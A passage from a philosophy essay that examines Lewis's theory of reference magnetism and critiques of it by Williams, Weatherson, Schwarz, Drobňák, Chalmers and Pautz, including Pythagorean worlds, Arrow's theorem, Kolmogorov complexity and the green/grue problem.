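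The length of the ordinary interpretation depends on physics. Imagine a world exactly like ours from the quarks up, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles. Lewis thought that perfectly natural properties occur only at the bottom level, so in this world the properties of quarks need definitions, and the definitions of everything made of quarks get longer. Another layer beneath that one would lengthen them again. Suppose, for illustration, that m is 10 million, that the ordinary interpretation takes 3 million connectives if quarks are fundamental, and that each further layer doubles this number.

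| Layers beneath the quarks | Ordinary interpretation | Arithmetical interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 million | 10 million |
| 1 | 6 million | 10 million |
| 2 | 12 million | 10 million |

With two extra layers, the arithmetical interpretation becomes the more eligible. The real figures are unknown, but Williams argues that enough layers would take the ordinary interpretation past any value of m. He calls the resulting worlds *Pythagorean*. Their inhabitants behave just as we do and accept the same platitudes, but according to Lewis's measure they are not talking about dogs. Some third interpretation might be more eligible than either, but that result would be no more welcome.

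Philosophers accept that hidden structure can partly affect what words mean. If the liquid in our lakes had a different chemical composition, "water" might refer to a different substance. But it is hard to believe that extra structure inside quarks could make people's names for each other refer to numbers.

Our own world could also be Pythagorean. The number m is huge, but so is the length of a definition of "human" in the language of physics, and nobody has grounds for saying which is larger. Physicists may not have reached the most fundamental level either. So even if our words do refer to what we think they do, someone who accepts Lewis's measure could not know it. Williams regards this as a reason to reject the measure unless it can be repaired.

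### Why does Daniels walk to the fridge?

For a global descriptivist, an interpretation fits as long as it makes the platitudes true. Lewis himself preferred to start with people's beliefs and desires, and to derive the meanings of their sentences from conventions about when to say and believe things. Williams left open whether Lewis's version of the theory faces the same problem, and Weatherson argues that it does not.

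Weatherson imagines a man called O'Leary who stands in front of an open fridge and says, "The beer is in the fridge." On the arithmetical interpretation, O'Leary asserts that a complicated mathematical structure has a certain property. He knows nothing about such structures, so it would be irrational for him to say this, and we shouldn't interpret people as irrational without a reason.

However, the mathematical claim is necessarily true, and Lewis distinguished contents only by the possible worlds in which they hold. By that standard there is only one necessary truth, and O'Leary already believes it. Weatherson therefore considers the hearer, Daniels, who wants a beer and walks to the fridge after hearing O'Leary. This makes sense if he has learned where the beer is. But a necessary truth is true wherever the beer is, so on the arithmetical interpretation he has learned nothing that would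 explain why he walks to the fridge.

Michael Morreau objected that the walk might be a remark in some elaborate sign language, which would make it a sensible reply to what O'Leary said about mathematics. Weatherson answered with an example that involved more effort. He once heard Mayor Bloomberg say that Lower Manhattan was being evacuated ahead of a hurricane, and he and his family, including an infant, packed up and left. Nobody would go to that much trouble to make a point about mathematics, especially to someone who couldn't see them.

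This seems a good reply. It makes fit more demanding, because an interpretation now has to connect what people hear with what they do. To make "The beer is in the fridge" true exactly when the beer is in the fridge, the arithmetical interpretation would need lists of numbers that vary with the beer's location. Explaining how they vary would require definitions of "beer" and "fridge", so the interpretation's complexity would no longer be fixed at m.

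Weatherson's reply rules out the arithmetical interpretation without comparing any lengths, so it doesn't defend Lewis's measure. It also can't break a tie when both interpretations already make sense of everything the subject does. For example, the purchasing agent's decision to buy the sealed crate is equally rational on both interpretations. Weatherson thinks naturalness still matters in such cases, but only by affecting what it is rational to believe.

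### Can the numbers be measured at all?

Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, defends the measure. He agrees that the arithmetical interpretation's fit is independent of physics, since it makes the platitudes true whatever the physics is like, but it doesn't follow that its length is too. If the fundamental properties are all physical, as Lewis thought, and nothing connects numbers to them, then the arithmetical interpretation has no definition in fundamental terms, and so no length to compare.

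Williams could reply that some mathematical properties are fundamental too. Drobňák objects that the lengths of the two definitions would then be in different units. Suppose the arithmetical interpretation takes 2,000 connectives to define in mathematical terms and the ordinary one takes 2,500 in physical terms. Calling the first more natural would be like comparing one high jump in centimetres with another in inches, and nobody has proposed a way to convert between the units. Drobňák concludes that rival interpretations must be defined in the same fundamental terms.

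Drobňák then considers how to define numbers in physical terms. One option is Ramsification, Lewis's method of defining a term by its role in a theory whose other terms we already understand. For example, we might define being stressed using a biological theory that mentions adrenaline, noradrenaline and cortisol, each of which would then need its own physical definition. Such definitions are long because they contain several others. Every number would need such a definition, but only some ordinary properties would, so he expects the ordinary interpretation to be shorter.

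Drobňák is right that fit and length are separate, and that Williams takes for granted how much the mathematical vocabulary adds to an interpretation's length. The complaint about units is less convincing, because Williams measures everything in one canonical language that contains both logical words and the predicates of physics. A more basic difficulty is that Henkin's method works with any objects, and Williams mentions atoms and fish as alternatives to numbers. We could use n of the world's smallest particles and single each one out by its physical properties and location. "Dog" would then apply to a scattered collection of particles. This interpretation is in the language of physics, as Drobňák requires, and adding layers between the particles and the dogs need not make it longer. Drobňák discusses only numbers, and his constraint would not exclude this interpretation.

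### Natural properties above the level of physics

The trouble with Pythagorean worlds comes from measuring naturalness from the bottom up. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams considers three ways to change this. One is macronaturalism, which allows perfectly natural properties at higher levels too. Jonathan Schaffer has argued that such properties exist wherever there are laws, causes and real similarities, which we find in geology and biology as well as in particle physics. If being a dog were perfectly natural, or had a short definition in terms of perfectly natural biological properties, the number of layers beneath the quarks would make no difference.

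The drawback is that this requires a much richer account of what is fundamental. If some biological properties are perfectly natural, some psychological ones might be too, and these could include belief and even reference. This would defeat the purpose of explaining belief and reference in other terms. Many philosophers also expect fundamental properties to vary independently of each other, but it is doubtful that two physically identical things could differ biologically. And since the boundaries of species are vague, the fundamental structure of the world would contain vagueness.

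Sinhababu (2009), in *Reference magnets are as bad as primitive intentionality. Psychologize!*, complains that the list would have to be longer still. Biology might put "orangutan" on it, but people also talk about corsets, film noir and Optimus Prime. If each of these needs its own basic naturalness, he argues, we have only replaced a mysterious reference relation with an equally mysterious list of the things words most readily refer to. Williams replied in the comments that "corset" need not be on the list, because an odd interpretation of it would force odd interpretations of words like "human" and "rigid", some of which would stand for natural properties. Corsets might also be fairly easy to define once biological and chemical properties were available.

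That is a reasonable answer for words that are closely connected to others. It helps less with isolated disagreements, such as the one about the colour of emeralds that nobody will ever see, unless colours are natural or have short definitions. Williams thinks macronaturalism would block most of the arguments for indeterminacy he knows of, including his own, but he is uncomfortable with revising our whole picture of the world to solve a problem about language.

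### Starting from comparisons

We are often confident that one property is more natural than another without knowing how to define either. Green is more natural than grue, and being human is more natural than being the permuted image of a human. Williams's second option is to take such comparisons as basic and give up on definitions. This would avoid the problem of added layers, and it wouldn't matter whether physics had a bottom level.

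But an interpreter has to choose between whole interpretations, and word-by-word comparisons can form a cycle, as they did with the three interpretations of "rock", "tree" and "human". Adding up lengths removes the cycle, but only because lengths contain more information than rankings. Suppose that for each word the most natural candidate has length 1, the next 2 and the least natural 3, so that every interpretation totals 6. If the length of interpretation A's candidate for "tree", already the least natural of the three, increases from 3 to 10, A's total rises to 13 and it loses to B, even though it is still ahead of B on two words. The rankings are the same in both cases, so someone who has only the rankings can't tell them apart.

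The same problem arises in elections. We can treat each word as a voter that ranks the interpretations. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, except in the simplest cases, no method of combining rankings satisfies four apparently modest conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, the method must

- cope with any coherent set of rankings;
- prefer A to B if every voter does;
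- not always follow the strict preferences of one particular voter; and
- compare A with B using only the voters' rankings of those two.

Williams finds the second and third conditions plausible for interpretations, but is unsure whether the others have a suitable equivalent. Morreau studies a related case in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (2013), where criteria such as fit and simplicity are the voters and scientific theories are the candidates. He uses a toy model of science to argue that the first condition is inappropriate there. But other versions of the theorem require only a sufficiently rich variety of rankings, and those versions do apply to his model.

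Hattiangadi (2020), in *Radical Interpretation and The Aggregation Problem*, uses this kind of result against Lewis's whole programme. An interpreter has to apply several criteria together, including charity, and Hattiangadi argues that either Arrow's theorem or a variant of it prevents these criteria from yielding a best interpretation. If this is right, even someone who knew every fact that wasn't about meaning could not work out the facts about meaning. In a more tentative seminar abstract, Hattiangadi suggests the intuitive explanation that charity and eligibility may be incomparable, so we can't trade one off against the other.

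Lewis can partly answer the objection from Arrow's theorem. The theorem applies to methods that use only rankings, and definition lengths also show how far apart two candidates are. But if fit and eligibility don't share a scale, the lengths alone don't determine how much fit an interpreter should give up for a shorter definition. This problem doesn't arise in a true tie, because the rivals fit equally well. The interpreter still needs to combine the naturalness of all the contents in each interpretation, though, and basic comparisons of naturalness don't provide the numbers for that.

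In his 2010 paper, Williams suggests that anyone attracted to this approach should take the eligibility of whole interpretations as basic, instead of the naturalness of properties. This would solve the combination problem by stipulation, but we could then find out which interpretation is more eligible only by asking which seems better.

### Measuring in English

Under Williams's third option, *parochial eligibility*, the interpreter still adds up the lengths of definitions, but writes them in a particular community's vocabulary instead of the language of fundamental physics. If the vocabulary is English, "dog" and "shoe" need no definitions, so the ordinary interpretation of English becomes very short, however many layers physics turns out to have.

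One objection is that English also contains "refers" and "believes". If we use these words to measure eligibility, and eligibility to explain reference and belief, the explanation is circular. Another is that the theory loses some of its predictive power. Lewis's measure was supposed to predict that Newton's word "mass" referred to rest mass. If the canonical language contains "mass", the theory predicts only that "mass" refers to mass.

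The theory also seems to give wrong answers about other languages. Suppose French speakers use "vert" much as English speakers use "green", but for slightly bluer shades. Then "vert" presumably stands for a slightly bluer colour. But English has a one-word definition of green and only a long description of the French colour, so measuring eligibility in English favours interpreting "vert" as green and treating French speakers as mistaken about shades near the boundary. French speakers who measured eligibility in French would likewise interpret "green" as the bluer colour and treat English speakers as mistaken.

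Williams's Ectoplasmians are a more extreme case. They live in a world made of something completely different from ours, and English has no words for its basic properties or for most of what they talk about. They could surely refer to the things around them, but English has no definitions of those things whose length we could measure. Lewis's original measure does better here because it would use the fundamental properties of their own world. An AI system trained on human writing is not obviously in their position, but we need evidence to tell how far its concepts resemble ours.

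In the 2010 paper, Williams argues that a more careful version could still work. We would remove words about meaning and belief, replace confused terms with clearer ones, and add terms for neighbouring properties, so that the shade English calls "green" has no advantage over the one French calls "vert". The clearer vocabulary would distinguish rest mass from relativistic mass. If rest mass proved more useful for explanation, we could again conclude that Newton was talking about rest mass.

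The Ectoplasmian case needs a different solution. For each choice of canonical language L, the method defines a relation between words and things, which Williams calls reference-L. He suggests saying that the Ectoplasmians' words don't refer in our sense but stand in another of these relations, based on a language suited to their world. This avoids the false result but requires accepting that our reference relation is only one of many.

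Even the choice between versions of English can matter. "Spork" is in the dictionary of 2000 but not of 1900, so whether sporks are easy to refer to depends on the date. Williams acknowledges that "grue" has been an English word since Goodman's work, which makes it as easy to define as "green". He doubts that this would cause trouble, because English has no similarly altered versions of its other words, and interpreting "green" as grue would clash with the rest of what people say. But a complete rival interpretation changes the other contents to match. "Green" then has an advantage only because those other changes are harder to define, and a vocabulary with more words like "grue" would make them easier to define.

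### How far does the choice of language matter?

Computer scientists have a precise result about this kind of dependence. In algorithmic information theory, the complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Write K_U(x) for the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces x in language U, where U is a universal language, one in which we can write any program at all. If V is another such language, then for a suitable U and V

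|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. To see why it holds, take the shortest program for x in V, and put in front of it an interpreter for V written in U. The result is a program for x in U, and it is longer than the original only by the length of the interpreter. The same trick works in the other direction. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, whose measures of complexity can never differ by more than some fixed amount.

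The theorem is about strings, but we can apply it to contents by asking for the shortest program that takes a description of a thing and determines whether the thing has a certain property. An interpreter for V would add the same fixed amount to the length of each of these programs.

The choice of vocabulary can affect which of two interpretations counts as simpler, even when both are very long, because their lengths can differ by very little. Kolmogorov thought the choice hardly matters for the complexity of a single long text, and *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports his view that the complexity of *War and Peace* is as good as unique. If a text takes millions of bits to produce, a difference of a few thousand is negligible. But according to *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016), the constant that limits this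 difference can in practice be arbitrarily large. *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that for any particular string there is a machine on which its complexity is minimal.

*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) gives a recipe for building such a language, and we can use the recipe to reverse the ranking of green and grue. Suppose that in U the shortest program for recognising green things takes 100 bits, and the shortest for grue things takes 130. In a new language V, the single digit 1 is a complete program that recognises grue things. Every other program in V is a 0 followed by a program from U, and does whatever that program does in U.

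| Content | Length in U | Length in V |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 100 | 101 |
| Grue | 130 | 1 |
| More natural | Green, by 30 | Grue, by 100 |

Every program from U still works in V with one extra bit, so V is universal too. The two languages differ by 1 bit on everything except grue, where they differ by 129. So c is 129, and the invariance theorem holds. But c is much larger than the 30-bit gap between the rivals in U, so the ranking can reverse. In general, switching languages can add up to c bits to one content and subtract up to c from the other, so a ranking is certain to survive only if the gap is more than 2c, which here is 258 bits.

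V is obviously rigged, but Goodman had a more even-handed example. Let a thing be *bleen* if it is blue and somebody observes it, or if it is green and nobody ever does. Someone who begins with "green" and "blue" can define grue as

(observed and green) or (not observed and blue),

which takes four connectives. Someone who begins with "grue" and "bleen" can define green as

(observed and grue) or (not observed and bleen),

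which also takes four. Each speaker's own word takes none. The two vocabularies can express exactly the same things and are equally simple in form, yet they give opposite verdicts by the same margin.

The choice of language could also affect permuted interpretations, which seemed to lose by a wide margin. Lewis's measure adds up the definitions of the predicates separately, so swapping Billy and the Taj Mahal adds length to every predicate's definition. A programmer would describe the swap once and add an instruction to apply it everywhere. The ordinary interpretation would then be shorter by at most roughly the length of that description, however many predicates there were. A change of language could much more easily reverse a difference of this size.

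### Does relativism return?

Suppose two auditors interpret the purchasing agent. They agree that the best interpretation is the most natural one that fits, and they measure naturalness by adding up definition lengths. One writes her definitions with "green" and "blue", and concludes that the agent believes the unseen emeralds are green. The other writes his with "grue" and "bleen", and concludes that the agent believes they are grue, and therefore blue. Both have counted correctly, but they disagree about which vocabulary to use, just as two interpreters can disagree about what is reasonable.

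Lewis would say that the auditors are not free to choose. On his view, the world has an objective structure, the canonical language is the one that matches it, and at least one auditor is using the wrong language. If there is such a language and it gives green the shorter definition, this answers relativism. Sider adds that we should aim to think in terms that match the world's structure, as well as to have true beliefs. Williams uses this idea to explain why simplicity in the canonical language should count for more than simplicity in any other. But nobody can write the relevant definitions in that language, and Pythagorean worlds are a reason to doubt that the results would be acceptable if we could. The repairs that avoid this problem either take judgements of naturalness at higher levels as basic, which the two auditors could also dispute, or simply choose a vocabulary.

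Williams is willing to accept that the choice of vocabulary may be a convention. He compares it to driving on the left or the right, where either rule works and we only have to pick one. Some conventions are clearly worse than others, such as a rule that everyone changes sides at midday, but the best ones may be equally good. He takes the idea from Field, who argued that different accounts of what individual words refer to could work equally well if they agreed about the truth conditions of whole sentences.

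The interpretations of "Billy runs" satisfy that condition because the sentence is true in the same circumstances on both. The auditors' interpretations fail it because they differ on whether the agent's belief about the vault is true, so choosing between their vocabularies is not as harmless as choosing which side of the road to drive on.

The auditors could limit their disagreement by agreeing on a range of acceptable vocabularies and accepting only verdicts that hold in all of them. If no two of these vocabularies differed by more than c, any content that led by more than 2c in one would win in all the others. This might exclude some very elaborate interpretations. It would not settle whether the agent believes that the emeralds are green or that they are grue unless the auditors had already excluded the vocabulary of "grue" and "bleen". They would need a reason for excluding it that didn't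 depend on the length of definitions.

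## Does naturalness act on content directly or through rationality?

The auditors might exclude the vocabulary of "grue" and "bleen" on the ground that nobody with the agent's records should expect unseen emeralds to be grue. This is a claim about good reasoning, not the length of definitions, and it suggests another way for naturalness to affect belief. On the standard reading of Lewis, unnatural contents count directly against an interpretation. On the indirect view, an interpretation is worse if it makes the subject unreasonable, and naturalness matters only because it affects what is reasonable. Some philosophers think Lewis held the indirect view.

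### Did Lewis believe in reference magnetism?

*Against magnetism* (Schwarz 2014) argues that no evidence shows Lewis ever held the standard view. Lewis had a theory of language, which he developed from the 1960s onwards and never withdrew. According to *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz 2006), this theory starts from conventions about whole sentences. English speakers try to say "it's raining" only when it is raining, and expect one another to do the same. These intentions and expectations settle what the sentence means. There are no such conventions for single words, so a linguist may assign them any values that give sentences the right meanings. Naturalness has a direct role only for sentences too long for anybody to understand. People have no expectations about these, so Lewis let the most natural extension of the rules for shorter sentences fix their meanings.

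The theory in *Putnam's Paradox* is very different: the correct interpretation is the one that best combines natural referents with making true whatever the community accepts. Schwarz thinks Lewis must have seen its faults. Suppose a community's whole language consists of "it's raining", "it's snowing" and "the sun is shining". They could use it perfectly well to talk about the weather. But if "it's snowing" is the only sentence they currently accept, then on this theory any truth would do as its meaning. The preference for natural referents would also allow words to have secret meanings. Suppose someone introduces "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. Being a member of the administration is a far more natural property, so "poiu" might mean only that, without anyone knowing.

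Lewis warned readers in the same paper that it would be better to begin with people's attitudes and go on to language, but that he would discuss the problem on Putnam's terms. Schwarz concludes that Lewis was offering the best reply available to someone who shares Putnam's assumptions. This would have been in character, since Lewis once criticized one of his own theories in a paper he published under a pseudonym.

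Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, reply that Lewis meant what he said. Conventions settle the truth conditions of whole sentences but not what each word refers to, and on their reading naturalness settles that. They also cite Lewis's letters, including one from 2001 in which he wrote that fairly determinate content, in thought or language, requires reference magnetism. Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, answers that the letters fit his reading too, because he agrees that naturalness constrains thought and so indirectly constrains language.

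He also doubts that the two theories can be combined. Imagine a community whose only mistake is to believe that all birds breathe fire. Everything they accept would be true if "breathe fire" referred to using air sacs for respiration, a fairly natural property that only birds have. By convention, though, "all birds breathe fire" is true only if birds breathe fire. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride can avoid this clash because they apply the conventions first and use naturalness only to choose among referents that give every sentence its conventional truth conditions. This rules out the air-sac property. Their reading is coherent, but it leaves naturalness little role in language, since it can no longer change what any whole sentence means.

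Schwarz has the most trouble explaining a footnote in Lewis's *Many, but Almost One* (1993). Lewis wrote there that some things are by nature more eligible to be referred to, and that we refer to them by default when we do nothing to favour other candidates. Schwarz is still about 99% sure that Lewis did not hold the theory in *Putnam's Paradox*, and 80 to 90% sure of his own reading as a whole.

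For anyone who wants to attribute beliefs, the two sides' agreement matters more than their dispute. Both accept that Lewis used naturalness to fix the contents of thought before considering language. Schwarz doubts that he needed to. If Mary orders mushroom soup, we could interpret her as wanting soup that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is looking. Lewis excluded such interpretations with a general principle favouring natural contents, but Schwarz suggests that we could instead rely on the more specific assumption that people don't think about soup in that way. Charity also requires more than naturalness, since it would be bizarre to attribute to Mary a basic desire for a saucer of mud, even though mud is hardly less natural than soup.

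### Two kinds of naturalness

Weatherson agrees with Schwarz that naturalness has no direct influence on what words mean, but gives it an essential indirect role. On his account, naturalness affects what it is reasonable to believe. Charity favours interpretations on which people are reasonable, so naturalness affects which beliefs they have. Their beliefs determine which linguistic conventions they follow, and so what their words mean. His best evidence is the passage in *New Work* where Lewis brings natural properties into the theory of thought, writing that charity will bias an interpreter towards attributing beliefs about green rather than grue.

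If Weatherson is right, "meaning is use plus naturalness" is a useful rule of thumb, not a theory. It helps a linguist who already knows which objects people call "green" and wants to know which property they mean, but it doesn't help someone interpreting from scratch. If "use" covers only the observable circumstances of speech, adding naturalness won't exclude the arithmetical interpretation. If "use" includes what hearers come to believe, as when Daniels walks to the fridge, then naturalness has already helped fix those beliefs.

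Weatherson's explanation of the bias towards green is that we need less evidence to believe that all emeralds are green than to believe that they are all grue. A little probability theory shows where the difference must lie. Let G be the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, H the hypothesis that they are all grue, and E the evidence that every emerald observed so far was green. Both hypotheses make E equally likely, so by Bayes's theorem

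P(G given E) ÷ P(H given E) = P(G) ÷ P(H).

The evidence doesn't change the ratio of confidence in green to confidence in grue, so someone who ends up nine times as confident in green must have started that way. The axioms of probability allow any starting ratio, so if it is unreasonable to start out favouring grue, some further standard must make it unreasonable.

Weatherson calls a property *E-natural* if it is reasonable to project it from observed cases to new ones without first learning that it is suitable for projection. A property is *M-natural* if it has the metaphysical roles Lewis gave natural properties, such as making things similar and appearing in laws. Weatherson rejects Lewis's assumption that the same properties are natural in both senses. We project colours easily, although they contribute little to objective similarity and are not central to the laws of nature. Being an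 electron is highly M-natural, but it seems reasonable to infer one electron's mass from another's only if we already know that electrons form a natural class.

His main argument concerns whole beliefs. For Lewis, to believe something is to take oneself to have a certain property. Somebody who believes that all emeralds are green takes herself to be in a world where all emeralds are green. Everything in such a world has the property of being in it, so sharing that property doesn't make things genuinely similar. The same is true of being in a world where all emeralds are grue, and neither property appears in any law. The two properties are therefore about equally M-natural, but the evidence supports believing that one has the first and not the second, so they must differ in E-naturalness.

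Someone who measures M-naturalness by definitions could object that the green property still has the shorter one. But length is a poor guide to what the evidence supports, as another of Weatherson's examples helps to show. Suppose an *emerose* is an emerald that somebody observes or a rose that nobody does, and a thing is *gred* if it is green and observed or red and unobserved. Then compare:

- "All emeroses are gred" means that observed emeralds are green and unobserved roses are red.
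- "All emeralds are grue" means that observed emeralds are green and unobserved emeralds are blue.

The two claims have the same form and nearly the same length. Anyone who has seen many emeralds and red roses has good evidence for the claim about emeroses, but no evidence that unobserved emeralds are blue.

Weatherson argues that everybody needs E-naturalness in some form. If all properties were equally suitable for projection, the emeralds we have seen would give us equal reason to expect the next one to be green, blue, red or purple, and we could never learn anything about unobserved cases. He is less sure what makes a property E-natural. Lewis thought the answer was the same in every possible world and that we could know it without investigation. Weatherson suggests that it may instead depend on which properties regularly cluster together in nature, or on how humans in fact project properties.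 He admits that this is far from the impression Lewis gives.

If human practice sets the standard, some of the relativism that Lewis wanted to avoid comes back. An auditor could still call it unreasonable to expect blue emeralds in the vault, but only because people don't reason like that. Creatures who projected grue would have their own standard, by which the purchasing agent would be more reasonable on the grue interpretation.

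Drobňák (2017), in *Epistemological Naturalness*, objects that Weatherson provides no way to measure how much evidence a belief needs. Judging by taste, we would group everything with a vanilla flavour under the name "vanilla essence". Chemical analysis finds two compounds, vanillin and ethylvanillin, which suggests that either one alone would be a better candidate for the name's meaning, though a baker has no reason to care about the difference. Which candidate is more E-natural therefore depends on which evidence we consider, and the answer may not agree with a measure based on fundamental properties. The missing measure matters less in a tie between two beliefs, where we need to know only which requires more evidence.

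### Making the subject as rational as possible

Williams has also come to favour the indirect view. *The Metaphysics of Representation* (Williams 2021) summarises the theory in his 2020 book of the same name, which builds up representation in three layers. The lowest is perception and action, whose states get their contents from their functions. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms. A particular bend represents a certain range of temperatures because the strip has the function of bending that way when the room is in that range. Williams thinks our senses represent things in roughly this way, and that the states controlling our movements represent the movements they have the function of causing.

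Beliefs need a different treatment because they can be false even when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, Sally believes on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, but it falls. Williams therefore takes the contents of perception and action as given, and holds that beliefs and desires have whatever contents make the subject most rational. The third layer is public language, which gets its meaning from thought through conventions, as in Lewis's account.

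Rationality here requires more than consistency. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams distinguishes *structural rationality*, which concerns only how a person's attitudes fit together, from *substantive rationality*, which is responding well to evidence and reasons. Someone with a basic desire for a saucer of mud could be perfectly consistent in pursuing it, but she has no good reason to want it. Structural rationality alone is compatible with too many interpretations, including "bubble" interpretations, which agree with the ordinary one about everything near the subject but treat her as agnostic about, and indifferent to, everything further away.

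Naturalness affects interpretation through good reasoning. Someone who has searched systematically and found 500 emeralds, all green, has a reason to believe that all emeralds are green. If she has no comparable reason to believe that they are all grue, an interpretation on which she concludes that they are all green makes her more responsive to reasons than one on which she concludes that they are all grue. To connect this with metaphysics, Williams adds the principle, which he admits is contentious, that the more natural a property is, the more reason we have to generalise about it. In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) argues similarly that bizarre properties are "impotent", in that they can't feature in genuine explanations, so a person who used them to explain her observations would be reasoning badly.

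On Williams's view, magnetism depends on what the subject does with a concept. Suppose a philosopher understands "grue" but refuses to generalise with it. Every stone she has called grue was also green, and green is more natural. Drobňák concludes that, if naturalness acts directly, her word "grue" means green. A defender of the direct view could reply that her explicit definition of the word is part of how she uses it. Williams's view avoids the problem because her refusal to generalise with the concept would be unreasonable if it stood for green, so charity favours interpreting it as grue.

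The magnets can also be properties that don't interest physicists. Suppose the members of a community blame people for whatever they judge to be "wrong". Williams argues that their concept stands for moral wrongness even if their moral theory is badly mistaken, because only judgements about wrongness would make that pattern of blame reasonable. If naturalness acted directly, an egoist community's concept might instead stand for failing to maximise one's self-interest, because that property could be just as natural and would make more of the community's beliefs true.

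### The demon with a tennis racquet

Imogen Dickie objects that natural properties sometimes explain nothing. In her example, which Williams discusses, Sally sees some red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do. In fact a demon is hitting them with a tennis racquet whenever it feels like it. Redness doesn't explain how balls move in this world, and neither does any contrived substitute for it. If ordinary contents are better only because they explain things, they have no advantage here, yet Sally can surely follow a ball with her eyes and think about that very ball.

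Williams replies that Sally's explanation is a good one, although it is false. She reasons well from misleading data, and an explanation that used a twisted property would not have been good even before anyone discovered the demon. This works only if redness keeps its special standing in a world where it explains nothing. Williams therefore distinguishes two qualities that a property might have:

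- potency\*, which doesn't vary from world to world, and which might simply be naturalness;
- potency\*\*, which a property has only in worlds where it features in true explanations.

In the demon's world, redness may have potency\* but it lacks potency\*\*. Williams and Dickie disagree about which of these a justified reasoner relies on.

To decide, Williams uses Alvin Plantinga's account of justification. A justified belief comes from a properly functioning part of the mind that aims at true beliefs and reliably produces them in normal circumstances. This seems to help Dickie, because in the demon's world a reasoner who looked for potency\*\* would avoid Sally's mistake. Williams answers that the demon's world is not normal, even for its inhabitants. He proposes that in a normal world every property with potency\* helps explain something, so looking for potency\* is reliable there.

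Sally is plausibly justified, as victims of misleading evidence often are. The definition of normality is harder to accept, because the only reason for it seems to be that it gives this result. The reply is also a problem for anyone who hoped that the indirect view would avoid Lewis's metaphysics. If redness is fit for good reasoning because of a quality it has in every world, then Williams still needs something very like a ranking of properties. Someone who preferred Weatherson's suggestion about human practice could say that Sally is justified because she projects colours as people do. That would avoid the ranking but make the standard a human one.

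### Could perception settle it instead?

Chalmers objects in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism* that Williams may not need a theory of good reasoning here. If functions already fix what perceptions represent, they might fix the contents of thought too. Suppose Sally can perceive things up to 100 metres away, and part of her perceptual state represents two things as a metre apart. When she believes what she sees, her thought inherits this content. She can then combine short distances in thought to think about something 200 metres away, beyond the range of her perception. Perceived colours could supply further detail in the same way.

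Williams answers that his account of function gives contents to whole perceptual states and not to their parts. Let S be the relation of being a metre apart, and let f be a permutation of objects. Define a new relation S\* so that, necessarily,

x bears S to y if and only if f(x) bears S\* to f(y).

Whenever some pair of objects stands in S, some pair stands in S\*, and vice versa. So if a part of perception has the function of responding to things that stand in S, it also has the function of responding to things that stand in S\*, unless functions can distinguish between conditions that necessarily occur together. Other deviant relations match S only locally, but that region could include the surroundings of Sally and all her ancestors. Williams thinks there is a fair chance that functions won't distinguish these relations from S either.

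Green and grue raise the same difficulty. Every green thing that has ever affected a creature's eyes was observed, so it was also grue. If we say that evolution favoured the creature's colour vision because the things were green, not because they were grue, we are already treating greenness as the explanatory property, which brings back the preference for natural properties at an earlier stage. Williams accepts that a richer theory of perception might still succeed, perhaps by drawing on causal theories of reference or on conscious experience.

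Chalmers also doubts that induction and morality help to fix content at all. We can easily imagine amoral agents, and almost as easily agents who fail to learn from experience, but it is much harder to imagine an agent who rejects the simplest deductions. Chalmers prefers *inferentialism*, on which some basic concepts get their contents from perception or in a similar way, and other concepts stand for whatever would make certain key inferences valid.

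But we can recognise agents who don't learn from experience by their odd behaviour, as Chalmers points out. Williams's theory allows for such agents, because no more reasonable interpretation would fit what they do. The grue-minded purchasing agent, by contrast, behaves exactly as a green-minded one would. Our ability to recognise bad reasoning when it affects behaviour doesn't show that reasonableness is irrelevant when behaviour fits both interpretations.

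### Pautz's objections

Pautz (2021) accepts interpretationism for some basic beliefs and desires but thinks Williams relies on the wrong facts. When Sally sees a tomato, the way it looks to her seems enough to give her a reason to believe something round is there. For Williams, the reason depends on the function of her inner state, and functions depend on things outside her, such as her evolutionary history. Williams considers a perfect duplicate of Sally who comes into existence by chance in a world with no other life. He accepts that this duplicate's experiences would give her no reason to believe anything about a tomato, even if they felt just like Sally's.

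Pautz's second complaint is about hidden facts. Williams originally required a separate inner state for each belief in order to exclude Blockhead, an imaginary robot that behaves like a person by looking up every response in a giant table. Pautz imagines a twin of an early human. The twin has the same experiences and dispositions, but his brain is a connectionist network with no separate state for each belief. When he sees a tomato and reaches for it, he surely believes that something red and round is there.

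Williams concedes this and revises the theory. The interpreter must now choose the most fine-grained kind of interpretation that suits the subject. If the subject thinks in something like sentences, the interpretation assigns contents to wordlike parts of its inner states. A subject that thinks with maps needs a different kind of interpretation. Among interpretations of the right kind, the correct one is still the one that makes the subject most rational. Williams says he never meant to assume that octopuses, aliens or future general AI would think in sentences.

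Pautz and Williams still disagree about whether inner workings can change a person's beliefs when experience and behaviour stay the same. Pautz supposes that your inner symbols for red and green swap for ten seconds, without affecting anything you experience or are disposed to do. He thinks your beliefs about colours clearly would not change. Williams replies that a creature could share Sally's experiences and actions while running on a lookup table, and would then be "as dumb as a toaster".

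Pautz and Williams also disagree about whether beliefs about large numbers require language. Pautz thinks no normal human without a language could believe that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth. Williams thinks one could in principle, given an extraordinary memory. He describes a herder without language who remembers each sheep entering a pen and closes the gate after the eleventh, and he sees no barrier to doing the same with much larger numbers.

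Pautz's last question is the most important one for naturalness. Sally's concept of adding might stand for addition or for something like quaddition. Her concept of a game might stand for being a game, or for a property that differs from it only in one remote possible world too complicated for her to understand. Williams prefers natural contents because of their role in explanation, but Pautz points out that the concepts of adding and of a game are not explanatory. For "plus", Williams would start from a programme in the philosophy of mathematics that builds arithmetic out of logic and a principle about when two collections have the same number. For "game", he has no separate account and relies on the overall search for the most rational interpretation.

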